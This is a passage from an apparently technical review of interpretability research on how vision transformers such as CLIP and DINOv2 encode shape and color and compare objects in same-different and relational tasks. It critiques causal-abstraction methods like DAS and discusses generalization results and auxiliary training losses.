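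The theory behind this inference is causal abstraction. It treats both the network and the hypothesized algorithm as causal models, sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. The network implements the algorithm if interventions on the algorithm's variables have counterparts in the network with the same effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a small network whose weights they set by hand. It receives four numbers, each 0 or 1, and judges equality between equalities, which is the logic of RMTS. Its first layer has four units:

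$$\max(0,x_1-x_2),\quad \max(0,x_2-x_1),\quad \max(0,x_3-x_4),\quad \max(0,x_4-x_3)$$

The first two units are both zero if $x_1$ and $x_2$ match, and one of them is positive if they don't. The other two do the same for the second pair. The later layers output "same" if both pairs match or neither does. The output for 0, 0, 1, 0 is "different". Copying the first two units from a run on 1, 0, 0, 0 turns the first pair into a mismatch, so the output changes to "same", as the algorithm predicts.

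Here the weights are in plain view, so the meaning of the swap is clear. In a fine-tuned CLIP model, the inference needs four premises:

- The edited subspace carries the variable in ordinary runs.
- The search for the subspace did not create the result.
- The edit works through a pathway that the network itself uses.
- The network could have produced the edited activations.

### Does the subspace carry the variable?

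Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can flip the answer even when the network never uses the swapped information. The effect needs two directions. One is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the property but no later layer reads it. The other is dormant. It has the same value in both runs, but it would change the answer if something activated it. A search that rewards flipped answers can settle on the direction halfway between them:

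$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}), \qquad h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big(v^\top h_{\text{source}} - v^\top h_{\text{base}}\big)\,v$$

In an invented example with two entries per token, the later layers ignore the first entry and answer "same" if the second reaches 4.

| Token | Disconnected entry | Dormant entry |
|---|---|---|
| Base, orange | −4 | 0 |
| Source, brown | 4 | 0 |
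| Base after a swap of the whole token | 4 | 0 |
| Base after a swap along $v$ | 0 | 4 |

The swap along $v$ adds half of the color difference in the first entry to the second entry. This flips the answer, although color did not affect it in ordinary runs. Swapping the whole token does not change the answer.

Makelov and colleagues found such a case in a language model that had to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. DAS located a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of a name, but earlier work had shown that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. MLP layers are especially prone to the illusion because many directions in their hidden layer have no effect on their output. In ViT-B, a matrix compresses an MLP's 3,072 hidden units into the 768 numbers that it adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer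 therefore don't affect the output, so DAS has many disconnected directions it could find.

No single matrix causes such a loss in the residual stream. A direction there is disconnected only if it affects no later head or MLP, and eight layers follow layer 3. In the same language task, Makelov and colleagues also found a residual-stream direction that held up under further tests of its role in the network, and they argue that swaps in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion. Lepori and colleagues cite this dispute as their reason for running DAS in the residual stream.

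According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a 2024 reply by Wu, Geiger and others argues that a genuine representation can lie at an angle to the directions that later layers ignore, so a swap that changes values along those directions isn't necessarily misleading. Suppose that the code for orange is (−3, −4) and the code for brown is (3, 4), and that later layers again read only the second entry. A swap along the line between the two codes also changes the first entry, but this is harmless because the second entry already varies with color in ordinary images, unlike in the table above. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the later conference version of the illusion paper, so the disagreement is probably more about how to interpret such cases than about whether they occur.

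The same-different models have an advantage over the language model because an object's color enters the network only through the object's own patches, so in the first layers these tokens must carry it in a form that later layers use. It is still unclear whether DAS found that form or a mixture like $v$. The control with the wrong source object doesn't settle this, since a disconnected direction also distinguishes a brown object from a green one. A better control would swap all 768 numbers of each object token for those of a brown cross at the same position in another image. If this whole-token swap failed at a layer where the DAS swap succeeded, the DAS result there would be an illusion. The comparison would be most informative at layers 3 and 4, where some of the information may already have moved elsewhere.

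### Could the search have created the result?

The rotation in DAS is one kind of alignment map, a reversible function $\phi$ that the researcher applies to the activation before the swap and undoes afterwards. The definition of causal abstraction also allows more complex functions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every network implements every algorithm.

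The assumptions are roughly that different inputs leave different activations and that some activation leads to each possible answer. Under these assumptions, $\phi$ can identify the input from its activation, compute whatever variable the algorithm calls for, and store it in its own slot. After the swap, the reverse function can return an activation that produces the required answer. The intervention can therefore succeed even if the network doesn't compute the variable itself.

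This has happened in experiments. With flexible maps, Sutter, Minder and colleagues reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the name task in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. On equality between equalities, swaps in small random networks succeeded more than 80% of the time. The original DAS finding that the first layer of the small trained network was the easiest to align with the algorithm held with rotations but disappeared with more powerful maps.

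The proof doesn't extend to linear maps, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues say the problem doesn't arise with such maps. Lepori and colleagues used a rotation and a mask, so their results are not trivial in this sense. But a rotation of 768 dimensions still has 294,528 adjustable angles, and a search with that much freedom could fit accidental features of its training pairs. Testing on pairs with colors not used in the search would guard against this.

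The same kind of search failed from layer 5 onward in CLIP and worked less well in MAE and DINO, which is evidence that the rotation cannot create a color variable wherever the researchers look. A more direct baseline would be to run the search on an untrained network with random weights, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues did. The network that Lepori and colleagues trained from random weights cannot serve as this baseline because it had learned part of the task.

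Because the search was restricted to linear maps, the failure at layer 5 shows only that the search found no rotation that still isolates a color that affects the answer. A nonlinear map might succeed at layer 7, but that would be hard to interpret, because the map could have computed the color itself. The dilemma of the title is that, without an assumption about how networks encode information, there is no principled point at which to stop making the map more complex. However, the map needed for perfect accuracy becomes less complex as a language model trains. This favors simple maps, because their success seems to reflect something the network has learned.

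Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example of a loose match between a circuit and an algorithm. Their circuit stores whether the first pair matches and the final answer, and it outputs the answer. It never stores whether the second pair matches, but this can be worked out from the two stored values, which agree exactly when the second pair matches. A reversible translation therefore turns the circuit into the step-by-step algorithm for RMTS. Under this translation, however, changing the first pair's judgment requires rewriting the rule that computes the final answer. Simply overwriting the stored judgment of the first pair would not change the output.

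The edit at layer 5 of CLIP is evidence against this kind of design. Adding one fixed vector to the tokens of a pair changes the final answer as the other pair requires, without any further edits downstream.

### Does the edit use the network's own pathway?

*Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can mislead too. It begins with a thought experiment about a language model that correctly matches verbs to subjects ("the key is", "the keys are"). The model is given one extra neuron, which records whether the subject is masculine or feminine. This neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. A linear map can still link the neuron to the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Swapping in a feminine subject then produces a plural verb, and the model appears to implement a rule that "the woman" takes "are".

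A parasite feature combines a direction that separates the inputs with a direction that steers the output, although the model does not connect the two. The first direction may carry information that the model uses for other purposes, and the second may be active in ordinary runs. The illusion described by Makelov and colleagues is a special case.

The class of maps matters because of how a swap reads and writes. For a single swapped dimension, Sutter, Yao and colleagues write the edit as

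$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \langle r,\; h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}\rangle\, w$$

where $r$ is the direction from which the swap reads and $w$ the direction in which it writes. A general linear map can choose $r$ and $w$ separately and make $w$ as long as it likes. A rotation has to use the same unit vector for both. Suppose the gender entry is −1.5 for masculine subjects and 1.5 for feminine ones, while the steering entry is −2 for all of them, and the verb becomes plural above 1. The best a rotation can do is to move half of the gender difference of 3 into the steering entry, which raises it to −0.5 and leaves the verb singular. A linear map can double the difference instead and raise the entry to 4.

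If the base and source tokens agree along a steering direction, swapping rotated dimensions can push the base along that direction by at most half the distance between the tokens, no matter how many dimensions are copied. This limit makes rotations safer than other linear maps, but the paper also proves that a rotation can find a parasite feature if the inputs are far enough apart compared with the range of the steering direction.

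The experiments used a rotation followed by a linear step on only two of the rotated dimensions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers looked for the variable that records whether to carry a one in two-digit addition. For example, if a swap removes the carry from 27 + 64, the model should answer 81 instead of 91. Earlier work had failed to find this variable with rotations alone. With the linear step added, the method found it, but the same method could also tie the carry to adding or subtracting any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible account of addition needs all of these variables. Removing the two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them. Removing two random dimensions left its accuracy at about 99.1%.

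For the rule that links gender to the verb, rotations were usually weaker than the richer maps but still had some effect. In GPT-2 Medium they did just as well. At the best layer, either kind of map raised the odds of the intended verb form over the other form about twelvefold on average. The paper doesn't explain why, so using rotations in the same-different study doesn't rule out the objection.

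*Parasite Features* proposes checks for the problem but no fix. One check is to remove the subspace and see whether performance on the task drops, though a model may compensate for the loss. Another is to move activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and record the output at each. If the feature is faithful, activations from ordinary inputs already lie in the regions that produce those inputs' outputs. With a parasite, activations from different inputs separate along one diagonal of the space, while the output changes along the other.

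The same-different task provides some protection against interventions that succeed merely by pushing the output toward one answer. In the language experiments, a given source value always pushes the output the same way, such as feminine toward plural. In the same-different task, turning an orange cross brown should change the answer to "same" if the other cross is brown, and to "different" if the other cross is orange. In the early layers, before much information has passed between the objects, the edited tokens in the two images are nearly alike and undergo nearly the same change, so a swap that only pushed toward one answer would fail in one of the two cases.

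Every swapped pair calls for a changed answer, so a swap that reversed whatever answer the network was about to give would also pass. Trials in which the answer should stay the same would rule this out. For example, if an orange cross is next to a brown one, swapping the orange for green should leave the answer at "different". *Parasite Features* also trained its maps on such no-change pairs. The control for the added directions in RMTS was already a test of this type.

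The most useful additional experiment would be to remove the color subspace by replacing the color part of every object token with its average over many images. If CLIP needs the subspace to compare colors, it should then answer "same" for an orange cross and a brown cross, but still answer "different" for an orange cross and an orange star. If it kept answering "different" for the two crosses, the subspace would be sufficient to control the answer but not necessary for it, as with the carried one.

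### Could the network have produced the edited activation?

An interchange intervention always inserts a value from a real run, so Geiger, Harding and Icard describe these interventions as limited to values that actual inputs produce. But this applies only to the inserted part. A DAS swap combines part of one token with the rest of another, and the network may never produce that combination. In the table above, ordinary tokens are (−4, 0) and (4, 0), but the swap creates (0, 4).

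*Addressing divergent representations* distinguishes two kinds of departure from the usual range of activations. As *Parasite Features* describes them, a departure is harmless if it occurs only in directions that later layers ignore, and pernicious if it triggers behavior that ordinary activations don't. Distance from the usual range is therefore not a reliable sign of trouble. Staying within the range doesn't make an edit trustworthy either, because a parasite feature can move an activation to a state that the model normally reaches only from other inputs.

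The same-different stimuli allow an unusually direct check of a color swap, because the models trained on all 256 objects have seen every combination of shape and color. If the swap changes an orange cross to brown, the edited tokens should match those of a brown cross, and the experimenters can generate a real brown cross at the same position for comparison. The swap worked as described if the edited tokens are about as close to the tokens of real brown crosses as those tokens are to one another, and closer to them than to the tokens of any other object. The distances would have to cover the whole token, including the part outside the color subspace.

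The other edits are weaker evidence, because neither the added "same" and "different" directions nor the made-up color vectors come from a real run. This casts some doubt on the successes with the directions and the failures with the color vectors.

### From control to explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept much of this criticism and still defend causal abstraction. They think explaining behavior means answering questions about what would happen if things were different. Researchers can answer such questions with a faithful map from network to algorithm because it lets them control the network. On this view, even a contrived map shows a kind of implementation, but they don't claim that every implementation explains much. A good explanation also has to predict what the system will do in situations nobody has examined yet.

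Their example is a child who has learned, with shapes and faces, to judge whether two pairs are alike in being same or different. If she does this by judging each pair and comparing the results, she should also succeed with arrows pointing up and down, provided she can tell the arrows apart. If she fails, she learned something narrower. They cite similar work on language models, in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle new versions of a task.

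A swap can succeed on new examples and still misdescribe the model. In one experiment by Sutter, Yao and colleagues, a swap made the topic of a review, food or entertainment, control whether a model called the review positive or negative. The swap worked on nouns and adjectives not used in the search for the subspace, and it made the intended label 37 times as likely relative to the other. Predicting the model's unedited behavior is a harder test, because the search could not fit that behavior.

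One such test would examine the models' own mistakes, without editing any activations. Geiger, Harding and Icard follow a philosophical tradition in which a representation must carry information about a property, the system must use that information, and the representation must be able to be wrong. Color swaps provide evidence about the first two requirements. The third could be tested on the roughly 45 of 6,400 ordinary discrimination images that CLIP B/16 misjudged. If the model called an orange cross and a brown cross "same" because one had received an unusual color code, the two codes should be closer together than in the images it judged correctly. If they are as far apart as usual, the error arose later, in the comparison.

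## Does a fault in either stage predict poor generalization?

The distinction between a bad code and a bad comparison might also explain why some models generalize worse than others. Lepori and colleagues argue that models with less cleanly separated codes are less accurate, and that a fault in either stage can stop a network from learning the relation at all. Their results also show that a network can have both stages and still fail, so a two-stage diagnosis is far less useful than it would be if having both guaranteed success.

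### Training on 32 of the 256 objects

To study generalization, Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned new copies of all six base-size models on images in which each shape appears in only two colors. There are therefore 32 objects instead of 256. Suppose that crosses appear only in orange and brown, and blue appears only on stars and bow ties. The researchers then tested the models on three kinds of image:

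- new images of the same 32 objects, such as orange crosses
- new combinations, such as a blue cross, whose shape and color each appeared in training
- shapes and colors that did not appear in fine-tuning at all

Storing shape and color separately should help most with the blue cross, because the network already has codes for "blue" and "cross" and has used both in comparisons. A network that gives each of the 32 objects its own code has no code for a blue cross. The pretrained models had probably encountered blue crosses before fine-tuning, however, so the test is strictly new only for the network trained from random weights.

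The tables give accuracy in percent, first for discrimination and then for RMTS.

| Discrimination | 256 objects: test | 32 objects: training images | 32 objects: same combinations | 32 objects: new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 99.3 | 98.1 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| DINOv2 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| ImageNet | 97.5 | 98.1 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
| DINO | 95.6 | 98.1 | 92.3 | 94.7 |
| MAE | 98.0 | 98.1 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
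| Random weights | 80.5 | 77.3 | 76.5 | 76.0 |

| RMTS | 256 objects: test | 32 objects: training images | 32 objects: same combinations | 32 objects: new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 98.3 | 100 | 98.0 | 98.3 |
| DINOv2 | 98.2 | 100 | 96.4 | 94.7 |
| ImageNet | 89.3 | 99.5 | 92.3 | 84.0 |
| DINO | 87.7 | 99.6 | 94.7 | 85.2 |
| MAE | 93.4 | 99.6 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Random weights | 50.1 | 49.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

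In discrimination, the pretrained models did no worse on new combinations, and DINO did better, so there was almost no failure of recombination that the quality of the codes could explain. In RMTS, performance fell on new combinations for only some models. ImageNet lost 8.3 points and DINO lost 9.5, while CLIP and MAE lost none.

In discrimination, four of the five pretrained models have the same accuracy, to one decimal place, on familiar and new combinations. If each test used its own 6,400 images, this many matches would occur by chance in well under 1% of cases, even for models that were equally good at both. The two tests may have shared images, or one column may repeat figures from the other.

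As with the full set of objects, a high discrimination score doesn't show that a network compares both properties. If the images sample the pairs evenly, a network that compared only shapes would score about 98.4% on familiar combinations. It would score about 97.1% on new ones if the test also draws on all 224 remaining objects. CLIP and DINOv2 scored 98.5% on both familiar and new combinations, and the other models scored below both shape-only figures.

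The published tables give accuracy on wholly new shapes and colors only for CLIP B/32. After training on 32 objects, it scored 98.0% on them in discrimination but 86.2% in RMTS, the harder task. Training on all 256 objects raised the RMTS score to 90.5%. With 32 training objects, CLIP scored 98.3% in RMTS on new combinations of familiar shapes and colors, so it recombined familiar properties well but was less accurate with unfamiliar ones.

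### Do cleaner codes go with higher accuracy?

Lepori and colleagues repeated the single-property swaps on each of the 32-object models to measure how well it separates shape from color. They averaged the best swap accuracy for shape and the best for color, which need not come from the same layer. In both tasks, models with a higher average were more accurate on all three tests.

The plots contain six models for discrimination and five for RMTS, because the researchers left out the network with random weights, which never learned RMTS. The researchers report no correlation coefficients, error bars or significance tests. To pass the usual 5% threshold, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 with six models and about 0.88 with five. The three trends for a task are not independent evidence, since they come from the same models and swap scores.

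The five pretrained models' accuracies on new combinations are within 3.8 points of one another, and the network trained from random weights is almost 19 points below the lowest of them. That network alone accounts for 80% of the variance in accuracy among the six models, so a line fitted to the discrimination plot would mostly describe the difference between pretraining and no pretraining.

Swap accuracy can seldom be much higher than ordinary accuracy. The two would therefore tend to rise together even among networks that had equally clean codes and differed only in how well they made the comparison.

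Comparing models with similar scores on familiar combinations removes some of this problem. DINO and DINOv2 are the best pair for this in the tables. In RMTS they scored 94.7% and 96.4% on familiar combinations, but 85.2% and 94.7% on new ones. DINOv2 also has the cleaner codes, which fits the claim that separate codes help with recombination. MAE fits the claim less well, because its codes are weaker than DINOv2's but it scored no lower on new combinations than on familiar ones. However, its accuracy had already fallen from 99.6% in training to 85.3% on familiar combinations, so its difficulty was with new images in general.

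The rankings of the middle models are also unstable. With 256 objects, MAE beat DINO in RMTS by 5.7 points. With 32 objects, DINO beat MAE by 9.4 points on familiar combinations. The number of objects may affect the two models in opposite ways, but variation between training runs could also produce the reversal. Training each model several times with different random seeds would show which explanation is right.

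The researchers call the link between separate codes and compositional generalization "not extremely surprising". The source images they generated for the swaps could contain shape-color pairs missing from training. Suppose the blue in a swap comes from a blue cross that was absent from fine-tuning. If the network encodes that cross badly, both the swap and an ordinary judgment about blue crosses fail. The swap score is therefore partly a test of new combinations, so its correlation with another such test is expected. The swaps did not change the models' weights, so they could not have improved the accuracy scores directly.

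Other research gives reason for caution about any general link. Lepori and colleagues cite a study by Locatello and colleagues, who found that the measures of disentanglement then in use did not correlate with later performance in variational autoencoders, networks that compress images and reconstruct them. Lepori and colleagues reply that many of those autoencoders never produced disentangled codes. That is a fair reply, but the positive evidence still comes from five or six models that also differ in training data, training objective and overall accuracy.

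### Building the stages into the training

Lepori and colleagues also trained networks from random weights on the 32-object data, pushing them toward separate codes or toward the two-stage order of attention. This evidence is stronger than a correlation, because they chose which push each network received and kept the architecture and images the same.

Without help, such a network reached only 77.3% on its own training images in discrimination, 76.5% on new images of the same objects and 76.0% on new combinations. These figures are almost equal, so the network failed to learn the training set rather than learning a rule that didn't generalize. This matters for the diagnosis because any change that sped up learning could raise all three scores. The very small learning rate, which suits pretrained models, may be one cause of the slow learning. Training methods alone can make a large difference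 in same-different tasks, as Gupta and colleagues showed with their meta-trained convolutional network.

The disentanglement loss is a penalty added to the ordinary training objective. It uses two probes that read each object token at layer 3, one for shape and one for color. In outline,

$$L_{\text{dis}} = \text{CE}\big(P_{\text{shape}}(h_{1:384}),\ \text{shape}\big) + \text{CE}\big(P_{\text{color}}(h_{385:768}),\ \text{color}\big)$$

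Here $h_{1:384}$ is the first half of the token's 768 numbers, $h_{385:768}$ is the second half, $P_{\text{shape}}$ and $P_{\text{color}}$ are the probes, and CE is cross-entropy, which is large when a probe gives the correct label a low probability. The probes and the network train together, so the network learns to make shape easier to read from one half and color from the other.

The loss does not penalize color information in the shape half of a token or shape information in the color half, so a token could hold both properties in both halves and still satisfy it. The restricted training set further weakens the pressure to separate them. If crosses are only orange or brown, the color probe can get a cross's color right half the time from its shape alone, compared with one time in sixteen by chance.

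The pipeline loss pushes attention into the order observed in CLIP. Before training, the researchers randomly chose 4, 6 or 8 of the twelve heads in each affected layer, and the choice stayed fixed. They rewarded attention within objects in layers 3 to 5 and attention between the two objects of a pair in layers 6 and 7. For RMTS they also rewarded attention between pairs in layers 8 and 9. The loss is

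$$L_{\text{pipe}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell}\,(1-\bar{s}_\ell)$$

where $n$ is the number of affected layers and $\bar{s}_\ell$ is the average score of the chosen heads in layer $\ell$ for the kind of attention rewarded there. Suppose four chosen heads in layer 6 send 50%, 40%, 20% and 10% of their object tokens' attention to the other object. The average is 0.30, so the layer contributes 0.70 to the sum. The loss leaves the exact pattern open. In layers 3 to 5, a head in which every object token attends only to itself would get a perfect score, although it moves no information between patches.

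| Task | Added loss | Training images | Same combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | none | 77.3 | 76.5 | 76.0 |
| Discrimination | disentanglement | 97.3 | 94.6 | 86.1 |
| Discrimination | pipeline | 95.6 | 93.9 | 92.3 |
| RMTS | none | 49.2 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| RMTS | disentanglement | 53.9 | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| RMTS | pipeline | 66.1 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| RMTS | both | 95.1 | 94.1 | 77.4 |

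In discrimination, either loss alone raised accuracy on familiar combinations by more than 17 points. In RMTS, neither loss had much effect alone, but the two together raised accuracy from chance to 94.1%. Lepori and colleagues conclude that repairing either stage is enough for a simple relation, while a more complex one requires repairing both.

The discrimination results don't fit well with the usual argument for separate codes, which implies that they help most on new combinations. The network with the disentanglement loss lost 8.5 points on those combinations, while the network with the pipeline loss lost only 1.6. The correlation between shape and color in the training set may explain this. A color probe that relies partly on shape works for orange and brown crosses but misleads the network about blue ones. To test this, one could train with the same loss on a set where every shape appears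 equally often in every color, and withhold some combinations only from the same-different labels.

The losses also provide information that the ordinary labels do not. A "same" or "different" label provides one bit per image. The disentanglement loss provides the shape and color of each object, or five bits per object if there are 32 equally common objects. The pipeline loss uses the experimenters' knowledge of which patches belong to which object, which gives the network part of the solution to the binding problem. Either kind of extra information might help a network that learns slowly, whether or not it produces the intended stage.

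A control could separate these explanations. The researchers could train a probe to name the object, one of 32, from the whole token, which would supply the same five bits without requiring separate shape and color codes. If accuracy rose as much as with the disentanglement loss, the benefit would come from learning to recognize objects early. If the model then failed on new combinations of shape and color, some of the benefit would come from separating the two.

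Even with both losses, the RMTS network dropped 16.7 points on new combinations. Errors in the two pair judgments would compound in this task. If a network judges each pair correctly with probability $q$, makes those errors independently and then compares the judgments perfectly, its accuracy is

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

because two wrong judgments also lead to the right answer. An accuracy of 94.1% implies that $q$ is about 0.97, and 77.4% implies about 0.87. The second figure is close to the 86.1% that the network with the disentanglement loss scored on new combinations in discrimination. The large drop in RMTS may therefore come mainly from a moderate weakness in judging single pairs of unfamiliar combinations. Reading the network's judgment of each pair with a probe would check this.

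### Which parts of the losses matter

The pipeline loss has separate components for different kinds of attention, and Lepori and colleagues also trained networks with each component alone. In discrimination, accuracy on familiar combinations rose from 76.5% to 88.8% when the loss rewarded only attention within objects, to 91.1% when it rewarded only attention between the objects, and to 93.9% when it rewarded both. Accuracy on new combinations was 84.5%, 87.5% and 92.3%, respectively.

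Rewarding only attention between objects thus worked slightly better than rewarding attention within them, although it did not directly train the perceptual stage. The aligned stimuli may have let the network compare corresponding patches without first assembling each object. The network may also have developed attention within objects without being rewarded for it, once the later layers could use it. Its head scores would show whether it did.

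For RMTS, the researchers trained models with all sixteen subsets of the disentanglement loss and the three attention components. Each table cell gives accuracy on familiar combinations, then on new ones.

| Attention rewarded | Without disentanglement loss | With disentanglement loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50.1 / 50.0 | 49.4 / 50.7 |
| within objects | 49.3 / 51.3 | 50.0 / 51.3 |
| within pairs | 48.9 / 50.0 | 85.6 / 68.7 |
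| between pairs | 50.0 / 50.1 | 51.0 / 51.2 |
| within objects, within pairs | 61.3 / 50.8 | 83.2 / 68.8 |
| within objects, between pairs | 49.8 / 50.9 | 49.9 / 50.5 |
| within pairs, between pairs | 51.0 / 50.8 | 87.7 / 76.5 |
| all three | 50.1 / 50.1 | 91.4 / 77.4 |

The four networks trained with both the disentanglement loss and the reward for attention within pairs all scored above 83% on familiar combinations, while none of the other twelve scored above 61.3%. This is the best evidence in the paper that a network trained from random weights needs help with both the codes and the comparison to learn RMTS. The result doesn't depend on one lucky training run, since all sixteen networks fit the pattern.

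The results for attention within objects are less consistent. When a network already had the other two ingredients, adding a reward for this attention lowered accuracy on familiar combinations by 2.4 points in one comparison and raised it by 3.7 in the other. The effect on new combinations was under one point both times. The disentanglement loss may make the reward redundant, because training the network to identify a cross from each of its four tokens by layer 3 already encourages each token to collect information from the other three patches. The networks may therefore still have needed a perceptual stage, even though they did not need a separate reward for attention within objects.

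Rewarding attention between pairs helped more consistently. With the other two ingredients present, it raised accuracy on new combinations by 7.8 points without the within-object reward and by 8.6 points with it. The final comparison between the pairs therefore seems to benefit from its own guidance.

The networks in the row for all three kinds of attention were rewarded for the full order of attention seen in CLIP. Without the disentanglement loss, the network scored 50.1%, no better than guessing. If the attention loss produced the attention it rewarded, that order isn't enough for a network to learn the task. The training accuracy of 66.1% suggests that the network memorized some images.

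Two RMTS results differ between the main text and the appendix, although the settings appear to be the same. With both full losses, accuracy on familiar combinations is 94.1% in the main text and 91.4% in the appendix, while accuracy on new combinations is 77.4% in both. With the disentanglement loss alone, accuracy on familiar and new combinations is 54.4% and 54.1% in the main text, and 49.4% and 50.7% in the appendix. The differences on familiar combinations are about six standard errors for 6,400 test images, too large to come from the choice of images. They probably reflect separate training runs, although a reporting error is also possible.

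The discrepancies don't undermine the main result, because a network at 91% has clearly learned the task and a network at 54% has not. But they mean that a change of three to five points between two rows may be noise, including the 4.3-point gain the main text lists for the disentanglement loss alone.

The experiments show that certain added losses make learning possible, but not that a missing stage holds back the weaker pretrained models, since Lepori and colleagues added the losses only to networks with random weights. Adding the disentanglement loss to DINO during fine-tuning would test this directly. If poorly disentangled codes cause DINO's trouble with new combinations in RMTS, its accuracy on them should rise from 85.2% toward CLIP's 98.3%. The reverse test would be to add a loss that mixes shape and color in CLIP's early layers, which should reduce its accuracy on new combinations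 more than on familiar ones.

### Two stages and wrong answers

The photorealistic test shows no simple link between having two stages and succeeding. Lepori and colleagues used the modeling program Blender to render 1,024 images, each with two objects on a table in a sunlit room. The objects come from 16 three-dimensional models that differ in shape, texture and color. Each pair appears in 32 images, with eight arrangements each seen from four camera angles. The program rotates every object around its vertical axis, and 11 of the 16 models look different from different sides. The textures of the table and background also vary.

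The researchers took the models they had fine-tuned on the flat shapes and tested them on these images without further training. The table shows the models' accuracy on these images alongside the order of attention on the flat shapes.

| Starting point | Attention within objects, then between them | Flat shapes | Photorealistic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | clear | 99.3 | 93.9 |
| DINOv2 | present, less clean | 99.5 | 48.0 |
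| ImageNet | loose | 97.5 | 53.0 |
| DINO | absent | 95.6 | 50.9 |
| MAE | absent | 98.0 | 52.4 |
| Random weights | absent | 80.5 | 49.9 |

With 1,024 balanced images, guessing would usually give an accuracy between 47% and 53%, so every model except CLIP was at chance. DINOv2 was at chance even though it attended within objects and then between them on the same images.

Lepori and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 might have failed because it followed the order of the two stages less strictly. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because DINOv2 also followed the order less strictly than CLIP on the flat shapes, yet scored 99.5% on them. Attention patterns show only which tokens exchange information, so DINOv2 could attend to the right tokens at the right depth and still exchange codes that don't match.

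Rotation is one likely source of mismatched codes. In fine-tuning, two matching objects always had the same outline in the same orientation. On the table, two copies of a mug may have their handles on different sides. A model whose shape code depends on the view would see two different shapes and answer "different", even if its comparison worked as trained. Alternatively, DINOv2 may encode both mugs alike, and the later layers may fail because the codes for three-dimensional objects are far from those of the flat shapes. Grouping is a less likely cause, because DINOv2 did well when Li and colleagues tested whether it could tell which patches of a photograph belong to the same object.

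Researchers can tell a perceptual fault from a relational one by giving the relational stage a good input. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar test of vision-language models, in which one step turns each image into a written description, without reference to the other images in the problem, and the model then reasons from the descriptions. A simple version for DINOv2 would render both copies of each object in the same pose and at the same distance. If accuracy recovered, the problem would lie in representations that change with the view. If it stayed at chance, researchers could look for a fault in the comparison or in the effect of the background.

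The share of "same" answers would also help locate the fault. A model that always answers "different" and one that guesses at random both score 50%, so the published accuracy doesn't distinguish them. But the first might have a working comparison but too strict a standard for a match.

CLIP's 93.9% accuracy is impressive for a model fine-tuned only on flat shapes, but it is limited evidence that both stages transferred. The 1,024 images come from only 32 pairs of objects, half of them matching. CLIP made about 62 errors, roughly as many as if it had misjudged every image of two pairs. The objects in non-matching pairs also differ in several properties at once, so a network could do well by comparing color and texture alone, as some CLIP models did in the tests of Tartaglini and colleagues. Rendering the same mug in two colors, and two different objects in the same color and texture, would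 test whether CLIP compares both shape and color in realistic scenes.

DINO and MAE are the exceptions in the other direction. They lacked two cleanly separated stages, at least as measured by attention and swapping, yet scored 95.6% and 98.0% on ordinary discrimination images.

### What the stages can predict

Of the five pretrained models, CLIP and DINOv2 have the clearest stages, and they are also the two most accurate in every test column for the flat shapes. If accuracy were unrelated to the stages, these two would have a one in ten chance of taking the top two places in any given column. The columns aren't independent, so the repeated result isn't strong evidence. CLIP and DINOv2 were also pretrained on the most data, which could explain their accuracy instead.

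The two stages are most useful for predicting generalization to new combinations in RMTS, where CLIP and DINOv2 scored 98.3% and 94.7% and the other three pretrained models scored between 84.0% and 85.3%. They would be a reasonable guide for choosing among these models for a relational task with familiar kinds of object, but would help little in ranking the three weaker models, because the ImageNet model's loose order of attention gave it no advantage over DINO or MAE.

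The stages stop being a good guide to generalization when the images change. On the photorealistic test, DINOv2 performs like the models that lack clear stages, which could not have been predicted from its results on flat shapes. The swaps showed that it encodes shape and color separately for 16 flat shapes and 16 colors, but they could not show whether it encodes a mug the same way from two sides.

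DINOv2's stages were not intact on the photorealistic images if "intact" means that the first stage produces matching codes for matching objects and the second compares them correctly. This definition would save the prediction, but a network that meets it gives the right answer almost by definition, so the claim would predict nothing. To test the claim, researchers have to measure the stages separately from the answers, on the same kind of images as the final test. For DINOv2, they would check whether two views of one mug receive similar codes, and whether swapping in the code of another object changes the answer, before counting how many pairs it judges correctly.

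## Do vision-language models show the same order of processing?

Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned each classifier to answer one fixed question about an image, whereas a vision-language model can answer whatever question a user types. An image encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns the image into a sequence of vectors. A small network converts these into the format of a language model's tokens, and the language model processes them along with the text and predicts the next word. Researchers who test such a model on relations usually explain the task in the prompt instead of training the model on it.

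In a vision-language model, the image passes through every layer of the encoder before it reaches the language model, so some or all of the perceptual stage may be over by then. Most of the experiments below examine only the language model, so "early" and "late" refer to its layers. The experiments show a shift from objects to relations that resembles the order in CLIP, but the language model's early layers seem to have a different role from CLIP's.

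### A choice between familiar objects and a familiar pattern

Minegishi and colleagues call their task relational match-to-sample, but it differs from the RMTS task in the earlier sections. Each image shows three objects whose colors and sizes follow a pattern. The model is given two sample images, both labeled with an invented name such as "XXX", and must choose which of two other images is also an XXX.

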